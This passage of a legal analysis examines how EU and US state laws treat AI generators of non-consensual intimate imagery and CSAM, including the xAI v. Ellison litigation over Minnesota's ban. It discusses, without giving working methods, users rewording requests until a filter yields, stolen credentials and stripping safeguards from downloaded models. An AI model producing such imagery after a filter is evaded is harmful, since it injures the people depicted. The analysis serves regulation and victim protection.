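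According to the preamble, a depiction is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, however unlikely the scene. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of Grok's bikini images would therefore fall outside it.

An edit counts as "manipulation" here only if it exposes more of an intimate part or changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Nudification clearly counts, but brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background does not, even if the person shown never agreed to the edit.

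That exception applies only to the NCII ban. On a literal reading, an AI photo editor would therefore need safeguards even against enhancing an abuse image of a child.

The second ban, on CSAM, uses the definition in Directive 2011/93, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting CSAM, explains that generators can produce it without starting from a photograph of a child. An authority enforcing the EU ban does not have to show that a real child is involved, though a prosecutor in the United States may have to, as *Anderegg* illustrates.

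The CSAM ban makes an exception where national law provides the "without right" defence that the Directive allows. The preamble's examples are police work and red teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. The exception helps developers only in countries whose criminal law has a defence for a company's testers, because the AI Act does not create one.

### Generators built for the purpose

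The Act is stricter with providers (developers that put a system on the market) than with deployers. A provider may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. This ban applies to both free and paid services.

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. If a website advertises nude pictures of any woman whose photograph a customer uploads, making those pictures is clearly its intended purpose, and a disclaimer forbidding misuse would carry little weight.

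Services that make sexual images of consenting adults are harder to classify. They may operate legally, but under the preamble they should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox where the user confirms that person's consent would hardly be enough, because it records only the user's claim.

Allowing nudity does not by itself make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) the intended purpose of a general-purpose generator. The developer could still be in breach under the second part of the provider test, which does not depend on intent.

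### Foreseeable generation without adequate safeguards

Under the text on EUR-Lex, a system that was not built to make NCII or CSAM is banned only if:

1. its design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable outcome;
2. that outcome is reproducible;
3. the outcome does not require significant technical modification; and
4. the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

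Foreseeability is usually the easiest element to prove. Since the Grok scandal, no developer of a tool that edits photographs of people can credibly claim not to have expected requests for nudity. A developer might still avoid liability if it had removed so much from the training data that the model could not realistically depict a naked body.

The Act does not define "reproducible". The word excludes a one-off result that nobody can obtain again, but does not specify how often the result must recur. If an authority submits the same request 100 times and gets a prohibited video 60 times, the outcome is reproducible on any reading. If it gets only one, the provider can argue that the failure was due to chance. The authority could reply that, at the same rate, a million such requests would produce 10,000 prohibited videos.

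It is also unclear whether the authority must repeat the exact request. The Act requires the outcome rather than the prompt to be reproducible, so different requests that lead to the same kind of video should count.

The third element limits a provider's responsibility for what other people do to its system. Retraining a model on thousands of new images is much more likely to be a significant modification than typing a different request, which does not modify the system.

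For the fourth element, the preamble lists possible safeguards:

- cleaning the training data;
- training the model to refuse;
- filtering requests and outputs;
- restricting how people may use the system;
- detecting abuse; and
- acting on complaints.

A provider does not necessarily need all of these measures, because they must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An outdated filter is therefore inadequate even if the company did its best, as is the newest filter if it does not work well enough.

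The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood, but its phrase "reasonable and adequate" suggests that some failures are acceptable. Courts can also use the preamble to interpret the article, though not to override it. If "reliably" meant "always", probably no generator capable of realistic nudity could comply, since even OpenAI's filters let some test requests through.

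The European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply on 2 December and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its 2025 guidelines on the older bans in Article 5 are not binding, and it accepts that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the bans mean. Guidelines also may not settle many individual disputes. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices*, its page on the older bans, that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

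### The duty to correct failures

Besides testing a generator before release, a provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The preamble expressly includes circumvention in this misuse. If a victim reports a video and the developer discovers that a certain kind of request gets past its filter, the developer should fix the filter as well as delete the video.

What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. A provider that runs the generator on its own website can change a filter within hours. The preamble suggests that such providers could also monitor and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. A provider that released a model for download cannot recall the copies on users' computers.

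The duty to correct also matters for systems that were available before the bans began. The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. A company could argue that it did this before 2 December 2026 and has done nothing prohibited since. Cooley says the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market. The duty to correct supports that view, because misuse of a system can be reported only after its release. However, the ban does not apply retrospectively to what Grok generated in January.

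### Cases A to D under the provider test

In case A, the generator complies with a plain request. If it has no relevant filter, the provider is very likely in breach. If it has a good filter that misses one such request in several hundred, a single video does not prove a breach, but the provider must correct the failure once aware of it.

In case B, the user keeps rewording a request until the generator complies. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Trying again after a refusal fits that definition well. According to the preamble, safeguards must also account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. The provider therefore cannot escape the ban just by showing that the user got around its safeguards.

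One success after six refusals is less clearly reproducible. The log shows only that the generator made the video once. An authority would need to submit the successful wording again, or try similar series of requests, and count how often the generator produces such a video. If the seventh wording works whenever someone types it, the six refusals do not help the provider, because the next user can start with the seventh. If nobody can obtain such a video again, the outcome is not reproducible and the provider has not breached the ban.

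The refusals are also relevant to whether the safeguards were adequate, because a provider with state-of-the-art abuse detection might have suspended the account before the seventh attempt.

Using stolen credentials, as in case C, does not modify the system. As in negligence, the theft matters mainly if the provider has relaxed its filters for business customers. It then relies on checking those customers, restricting what they may do and protecting their logins. Those measures could be adequate, since the preamble counts usage restrictions as safeguards. After a theft, the provider would have to block the stolen credentials.

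In case D, the provider's defence depends largely on how difficult it was to remove the filters. The provider will struggle to argue that a change is significant if any user can make it in a moment. If the change took skilled work and produced a substantially different model, the original provider has a good defence. Modified open models raise further problems, however.

### Deployers and private users

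A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes perfume commercials with a poorly safeguarded generator is not in breach if the generator accidentally adds nudity. The agency would be in breach if it set out to make NCII, even if its staff had to circumvent strong safeguards.

The Act excludes personal non-professional activity, so most people who make sexual deepfakes are not deployers and do not ordinarily breach it, but someone who sells such videos as a business does.

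The law is less certain for a private user who posts such a video publicly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that data-protection law's exemption for personal activities did not cover a woman who published information about her colleagues on an open website. A court might reason similarly about a public post on X. But the AI Act's exemption also refers to whether the activity is professional, and posting a video out of spite is not a professional activity.

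### Who enforces the bans

The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok appears to fall into both categories, since the same corporate group develops the model and has built the chatbot into X.

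National authorities supervise most other systems, which would usually include a small nudification service that runs on another company's model. They also supervise most deployers, so an agency that used Grok to make NCII would answer to a national authority even though the AI Office supervises Grok's provider.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, order a company to explain its system, and have the system withdrawn from the market. It can accept binding commitments instead of finding a breach. If a company ignores its decisions, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system outside its remit can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

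The maximum fine for breaking the bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million. But under Article 99, small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two figures, so a nudification business with a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000. An order to withdraw the service may therefore deter such a business more than the fine.

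Enforcement has started unevenly. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. It is too early to judge the ban after one day, but many of these sites operate from outside the EU and will be hard to fine.

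The Commission is also questioning the companies that lead users to such services. On the day the bans began, it used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading.

Other sites may escape the AI Act because they only link to someone else's generator, and so probably neither place it on the market nor use it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Another category, covering 22 MEPs, consisted of "gateway" pages that put links to generation tools beside a politician's portrait or biography. The researchers want the ban to cover these pages.

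### What the person depicted can claim

Fines go to public funds, and the Act gives victims no right to claim damages. The person depicted can complain to an authority, and the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises.

The European Commission also tells individuals that they can enforce the bans "directly in court". National courts apply EU regulations directly, so a judge might order a provider to stop offering a prohibited generator. A victim who wants compensation needs a basis in national law, and the preamble leaves intact national remedies for privacy, dignity and the use of a person's image. German courts, for example, can award damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect people like the claimant. A breach of the ban may also help the victim prove that the software was defective under the EU's new product liability rules.

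Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. But a victim who never used the generator may not count as one of its consumers, so this route better suits people whose own accounts or photographs were part of the service.

### Marking and disclosing other fakes

The new bans do not cover a fake video of a politician taking a bribe or a doctor recommending a useless medicine. For videos like these, the Act relies mainly on telling viewers that the content is artificial.

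Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated images, video, audio and text in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market from that date, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

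Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on deployers. Since 2 August, anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic. For satire, fiction and other creative work, the deployer may disclose this in a way that does not spoil the work. The maximum fine under either rule is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is again whichever is lower.

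Private users have no duty under Article 50 to disclose that a video is AI-generated. A private user who removes the mark from a fake video and posts it does not breach that article, though he may break other laws. Disclosure does not make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) lawful, since the person depicted still has not consented.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into finished products. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models, a large enough video-generating model can qualify. All providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

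Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The original Act's preamble mentions the spread of illegal content as a systemic risk, so providers could have to consider large-scale NCII. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which may also become a benchmark for reasonable care.

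These duties may not reach the model that makes the video. A company can connect a relatively small video model to a much larger chatbot, and only the chatbot's model might pass the threshold. The bans in Article 5, however, apply to the finished system, whatever the size of the models inside it.

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

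## US state laws aimed at the tools

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's ban on generators that lack adequate safeguards. Several states have passed laws against the tools themselves, but they differ on what makes a company liable. In Texas and Tennessee, liability depends mainly on what the tool is for. California also holds a company liable if it knowingly or recklessly helps someone else make and spread a sexual deepfake. Minnesota requires no fault, but a federal appeals court halted enforcement of its law in October 2026 while xAI challenges it.

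### Liability for a tool's purpose

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Because of the word "sole", the ban does not apply to a company that also intends its generator for other uses, such as making advertisements, however weak its filters are. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and companies that follow a recognised risk framework have a defence.

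A second Texas law, *S.B. No. 441*, covers criminal and civil liability for "artificial intimate visual material". Its final text defines a nudification application as one "primarily designed and marketed" to produce such material, so design alone is not enough. A website that advertises undressing people easily fits the definition, but one that offers the same function and calls itself a photo editor could argue that it isn't marketed for that purpose. A general-purpose generator with a "spicy" mode has a stronger argument, since most of what it does is unrelated to such material.

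Texas legislators also wanted to cover businesses other than the tool's maker. A Senate committee's version of the bill applied to anyone who processes payments for the material. According to a House committee's summary of the bill, websites and apps would have to acknowledge a removal request within 24 hours and remove the material within 72 hours. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a removal deadline one day shorter but, unlike the Texas bill, does not let the person depicted sue over a breach.

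Tennessee's law, passed in 2025, covers only CSAM. It is a felony under the law to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create such material with AI. Like the British offence of making a CSAM generator, it targets people who adapt a model for abuse rather than the company that built the original.

Laws of this kind are fairly easy to defend in court, because a tool built only to make unlawful pictures has little claim to protection. They are also easy for ordinary developers to obey. But they don't cover Grok, the generator behind the largest known episode, because nobody could plausibly say that it exists only, or even primarily, to undress people.

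### Liability for knowing or reckless help

California law already let people sue those who create and disclose sexual deepfakes of them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, extended that law to those who help. It covers anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the prohibited conduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

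According to an analysis for the California Legislature, victims often cannot get redress from the main offenders, while the businesses that support those offenders, such as hosting providers, payment processors and promoters, have faced few legal consequences.

The bill is stricter with a "deepfake pornography service", one whose main purpose is making this material, than with other companies. It treats the operator as having created and disclosed the material and presumes that the operator knew the person depicted had not consented, so the operator cannot blame the customer who uploaded the photograph. A supplier that keeps such a service running can also face a presumption against it if it does not stop within 30 days of receiving evidence of what the service does.

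For a general-purpose generator, the plaintiff has to prove knowledge or recklessness. This is easier to prove than the intent that federal criminal law requires of an accomplice. Suppose a developer learns from its own tests that its generator undresses people on request, and releases it anyway. A prosecutor might fail to prove that the company wanted anyone to use the generator this way, but a plaintiff in California could argue that it ignored an obvious risk.

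Under California's test, a user's circumvention of safeguards helps the developer. In case B, the six refusals are evidence that the developer took the risk seriously. That evidence is weaker if the developer had known for months that a certain kind of request got through and did nothing about it. The test therefore gives companies a reason to fix known failures, although the statute does not require any particular safeguard. It also gives them an incentive to avoid learning about failures, though a weaker one than criminal law does.

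The claim also requires the user to have disclosed the video, so a developer is probably not liable under this statute for aiding a user who keeps it to himself. Under the definition that CalMatters reproduces, the material must show the person nude or apparently involved in sexual conduct, which would exclude most bikini pictures.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota legislators passed the bill after three women testified in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony. One of the women, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. One House member and no senators voted against the bill.

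Section 325E.91 of the Minnesota Statutes, set out in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

Minnesota takes its definition of "intimate part" from its sexual assault law, which uses the term broadly enough to include the inner thigh. The attorney general's office said in a memorandum that the ban applies when a tool takes a picture of someone fully dressed and puts him in a Speedo, though not to a photograph of a swimmer wearing one. Minnesota's ban could therefore cover many of Grok's bikini images, which fall outside both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's ban.

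The definition applies less clearly when a user types a famous person's name and uploads nothing, because there is no original to compare the video with unless a court treats any existing photograph of that person as the original. The words "or generated" suggest that legislators meant to cover more than edits, but the definition seems to have been written with an uploaded photograph in mind.

Anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and must not nudify an image on a user's behalf. A separate rule bans anyone from advertising or promoting such a service. The law applies regardless of whether the person depicted consented, anyone published the image, or the company knew about it.

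The law also contains no express defence for reasonable safeguards. The closest thing to one is the word "allow" in the first prohibition. In ordinary English, "allow" can mean either to permit something or merely to fail to prevent it. If it means "permit", a developer could argue that it did not allow the seventh attempt in case B, having refused the previous six, or the thief's access in case C. But the second prohibition does not use the word "allow". A hosted generator that makes the video a user asked for has arguably nudified an image on the user's behalf, even if the developer tried to prevent it.

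The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A court could impose much less, but there is no limit on the total. A service that produced 200 such videos could face penalties of up to $100 million. The money goes to an account for victims of crime (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Act Summary*).

The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual damages, including for mental anguish, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. She does not need a physical injury or a diagnosis, a requirement that is one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim. A Minnesota court has jurisdiction if either side lives in the state, although the US Constitution still requires some connection between the defendant and Minnesota.

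One clause leaves Section 230 unchanged, so if a court decided that the user was the sole provider of a generated video, the developer could avoid the penalties and defeat the victim's claim.

The three designs produce quite different results for the company that runs the generator:

| Design | What the company must have done | Site that advertises nudification | General-purpose generator in case B |
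|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Texas, Tennessee) | Built or marketed the tool for the unlawful use | Liable if the material falls within the law | Not liable |
| Knowledge or assistance (California) | Known of the conduct or recklessly helped | Liable, with knowledge presumed | Liable only if it ignored a known failure |
| No fault (Minnesota) | Allowed the use or made the image | Liable | Probably liable, unless "allow" or the skill exemption protects it |

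### Whether evading a filter takes "technical skill"

Minnesota's ban does not apply to a service that "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify an image or video". The law defines technical skill as a substantial use of "individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a person who directs, shapes or controls what the service produces. Legislators evidently wanted to spare ordinary editing software, which can put a nude body onto a photograph only if the user does most of the work. But if a generator's filters are so good that only a skilful user can get past them, its developer might argue that the service requires technical skill and is therefore exempt.

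The text gives this argument some support. Writing prompts can fairly be described as directing and shaping the output, and the definition covers technological as well as artistic skill. Judges also tend to read laws that impose heavy penalties narrowly. The result would make some sense as policy, because it would shield developers with strong safeguards from liability but not those whose generators carried out plain requests. This would give the law the safeguards defence it otherwise lacks.

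There are better reasons to reject the argument that the exemption applies when a user gets past a filter. The user's skill must go into the output, but this user applies it to the filter, and the generator still produces the body, lighting and movement by itself. The exemption also depends on what the service requires of users in general. If one person finds wording that works and others can copy it, the service requires no skill from them. The user in case B may simply have tried seven times, which takes persistence rather than skill.

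The attorney general's office reads the exemption as preserving work such as "photoshopping an image", and argues that the banned tools make a human's contribution irrelevant. This reading does not bind a Minnesota court, but a federal court must consider it when a company challenges the law as a whole. Relying on the exemption would be awkward for xAI, because the company states in its own complaint that anyone can use Grok's image tool.

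A developer might have a stronger claim to the exemption if a user had to rebuild a downloaded model before it could make such images, because the user's skill would at least go into the system that produces the picture.

### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, which freezes matters for a short time until a court can hear both sides properly. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. His decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), reasoned that a company that waits nearly three months after a law is signed probably does not face immediate harm.

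xAI next sought a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the whole lawsuit. To get one, a plaintiff must show among other things that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money cannot put right. Frank refused again on 4 September. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he wrote that xAI would have acted more quickly if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm".

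By then xAI had already changed its product. It said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and reported blocking or restricting over 10% more image-editing requests from the state, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). These changes weakened xAI's claim that it urgently needed protection from fines. They also show that a national service can apply a stricter rule in one state, though it is unclear from the figure how many of the extra blocked requests were harmless.

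Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal, and by 9 September he had refused that too (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

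On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted xAI's request to put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

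Appeals courts normally grant this kind of relief only if they see some chance that the appeal will succeed, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it is hard to conclude more than that. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in February the same court refused to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask. In xAI's case, the judges may have considered a three-month delay more forgivable, or may have been more worried about the law's effect on speech.

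The order's reach is also uncertain. xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement only against xAI, but news reports describe the whole law as paused. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an injunction against him does not ordinarily bind private plaintiffs. A woman depicted in a nudified image might therefore still be able to sue under the law, though her claim would fail if the courts later held the law unconstitutional. There appears to have been no further ruling as of early December 2026.

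### Whether a ban on a tool restricts speech

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without consent. It objects to how the state has done it. The level of protection that applies depends partly on whether the ban regulates speech because of its content. If it does, the state must normally show that the ban is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. If it does not, the state has to show only that the ban serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

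Minnesota first responds that the ban regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain function. The state cites rulings that allowed governments to restrict software for breaking digital locks and computer code for making guns. xAI relies on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The state replies that a newspaper is a speaker, while xAI only supplies a tool that others may use to speak.

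The comparison with lock-breaking software is not very convincing. Deciding whether a generator has broken Minnesota's law requires looking at what the picture shows, which is close to the usual description of a content-based rule. The state may still be right that the company has a weak claim to be the speaker. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) raised the underlying question of whether the speech rights in AI output belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result.

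The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, since its terms forbid the images those users would want to make and it has sued some of them. MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) reports that Ellison has asked the court to dismiss the case partly for this reason. The argument is weaker for users who would make lawful pictures that stricter filters now block, because xAI's interests are much closer to theirs.

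This line of argument may hurt Minnesota's case later. The state's memorandum says that helping users to generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does". If that is true, xAI can more easily claim that the users provided the content and that Section 230 protects the company. xAI, however, would find it hard to combine a Section 230 defence with a claim that Grok's output is xAI's own speech.

The law is probably weakest where it covers consensual images. xAI's lawyer told Frank that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. Minnesota answers that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. But courts do not usually let a government forbid one way of making a lawful picture just because another exists, and an actor who has agreed to a synthetic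 nude scene may have good reasons not to undress.

The state relies on *Casillas*, in which its supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images. That statute required proof that the person depicted had not consented to the sharing and that the defendant knew or should have known this. The court treated such limits as reasons the statute was narrow enough, but section 325E.91 contains neither requirement.

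Satire raises a similar difficulty. xAI gives the example of turning a male politician into a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says the law exempts parody because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But a viewer might realise the scene is a joke and still believe the chest is the politician's. The memorandum also suggests that satirists use Photoshop, but that would limit this kind of political humour to people who know how to use it.

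xAI also attacks liability without fault. It argues that the law treats a company that forbids nudification and enforces its ban like one that encourages it, and that the threat of penalties will make careful companies block lawful pictures. *Smith v. California* supports this, because the Supreme Court feared that booksellers who were liable for books they had not read would stock only the few they had. A generator's developer is in a different position from a bookseller, since its software can examine every picture before anyone sees it. But no filter is perfect, so liability for every failure would still encourage over-blocking.

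Minnesota responds that xAI evidently knows how to identify illegal uses, having counted more than 70,000 reports in 2026, "yet it has failed to stop the flood". This is good evidence of a problem, but it does not justify also holding a company liable if its safeguards worked well. The state's reply would better support a law that punished inadequate safeguards than it supports this one.

The state makes a stronger argument when it explains why laws against sharing are not enough. To enforce them, someone has to find the image, identify who made it and hope that a court has jurisdiction over that person. In FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, Molly Kelley, one of the women who testified, said that "the harm here is at creation". That supports acting against the tool, though a law could do so and still make exceptions for consent and adequate safeguards. At the hearing, xAI's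 lawyer suggested a "safe harbor" for companies that act in good faith.

Minnesota's best defence may be procedural, because xAI is asking the court to strike down the law before anyone has enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The law has many legitimate applications, to CSAM, obscenity and NCII, and the state says that xAI has offered no figures on how much lawful material the ban would block. xAI might therefore lose this challenge but win a later one if the state tried to penalise it over an image that the person depicted had requested.

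### The federal challenge to state laws

On 18 August, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party to the suit. The statement supported much of xAI's case but took no position on the injunction. The department argued that federal law is narrower than Minnesota's because it requires knowledge, exempts matters of public concern and applies to images of adults only when they have not consented. It gave the example of a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law might penalise and federal law would not. It also warned that differing state rules could hold back the industry, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ throws support behind xAI's fight against Minnesota AI nudification ban*.

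None of this establishes that federal law overrides Minnesota's. A state may usually be stricter than Congress unless a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A developer can obey both Minnesota's law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act by refusing to nudify anyone and removing images within 48 hours. The Act also has no clause that displaces state law. For now, Section 230 is the more serious federal obstacle to Minnesota's law.

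The Justice Department went further in Colorado, where xAI is challenging a law on discrimination by algorithms. In April 2026 the department asked to join that lawsuit as a party, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint alleges that Colorado violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and does not concern speech or sexual images.

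Both filings follow from an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration needs either a court victory or an act of Congress to override one. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national standard that would leave state child-safety laws in place. Minnesota's ban protects children and adults in the same sentences, so it is unclear how much of the ban this exception would preserve.

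In March 2026 the White House recommended to Congress that states not be allowed to penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It also recommended letting states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, including bans on generated CSAM.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on such laws. No general pre-emption law appears to have passed by early December 2026, and any bill still pending lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

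If Congress adopted the recommendation on third parties, xAI's position in these lawsuits would largely become law. Minnesota could not penalise a developer in case B, because the user broke the law by posting the video. It could not do so in case A either, where the developer had no safeguard. The proposal covers only unlawful conduct by third parties, so, oddly, it might not protect a developer whose user kept the video to himself in a state where privately making a sexual deepfake of an adult is not a crime.

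## Downloadable models whose safeguards are removed

In case D, the user downloads a model and removes its filters before he makes the video. He can do this because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn a request into a picture. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion this way, as did the Chinese company Alibaba with its Wan family of video models.

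A developer that runs its generator as an online service can respond to misuse by adding a safeguard, changing how it screens requests or, in extreme cases, withdrawing the model, as Louk points out. None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to suspend. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and those who prefer the old version have a reason to keep it.

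*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the anonymous message board 4chan, attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. These figures show that case D is common, although one forum cannot represent the whole trade, and Grok, which runs on its owner's servers, produced far more sexualised images.

### From the original model to the finished video

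Up to three other parties may stand between the original developer and the user: someone who modifies the model, a site that hosts the modified version and the operator of an app that runs it. The user in case D modifies the model himself, but most users can download a modified model or pay for an app.

The original developer knows that some people will modify its model for sexual purposes, but does not know who they are or whom they will depict. It can prevent misuse only before release, by choosing the training data, testing the model and deciding whether to publish the weights.

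The modifier knows much more. A person who retrains a model on pictures of one woman so that it can depict her nude cannot plausibly claim another purpose. The modifier could also prevent the harm completely by not making the modified model, or limit the harm by not publishing it.

A hosting site can see a model's name, description, sample pictures and download count. The two largest such sites are Hugging Face and Civitai, both American, according to Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026). It reported that in April 2026, two thirds of Hugging Face's top trending models for making video from pictures and text were devoted to sexual scenes. That alone does not make the models unlawful, since the scenes might not show real people.

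A site that deletes a model cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) analysed about 35,000 models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. OII's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports that Civitai later committed to removing such models. By then people had downloaded them nearly 15 million times.

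An app operator runs the model on a server for its customers, so it receives every request and can filter, log or refuse it. The operator could therefore put back many of the safeguards that the modifier removed, but few seem to try. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that, of 155 face-swapping apps researchers tested, 109 could make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and another 16 refused only some attempts.

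The user knows whom he is depicting and whether she agreed. He can prevent that video, but not the next person's.

### How nudification services are assembled

Decode, an Indian news outlet, and Tattle, a research organisation, spent three months tracing the businesses behind the nudification of Indian women. Every video model they analysed was a modified version of Wan. The modifications needed little data and could run on a personal computer.

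Customers mostly reach these models through automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram. A reporter logged more than 30 of these accounts and found that at least a dozen sent requests to the same underlying service, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Following the Money* (2026). An account that looks like an independent business may therefore only relay requests to a shared service. Closing the account leaves that service running, and the operator can open another account.

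Other people earn money from the trade without working on the model. Local agents convert rupees into credits for a margin, and customers who recruit others earn commission. The investigators examined 31 websites, and 27 of them used Cloudflare, a company whose network speeds up websites and hides where their servers are. Many services require users to upload only pictures of people who have consented, but have no way to enforce this.

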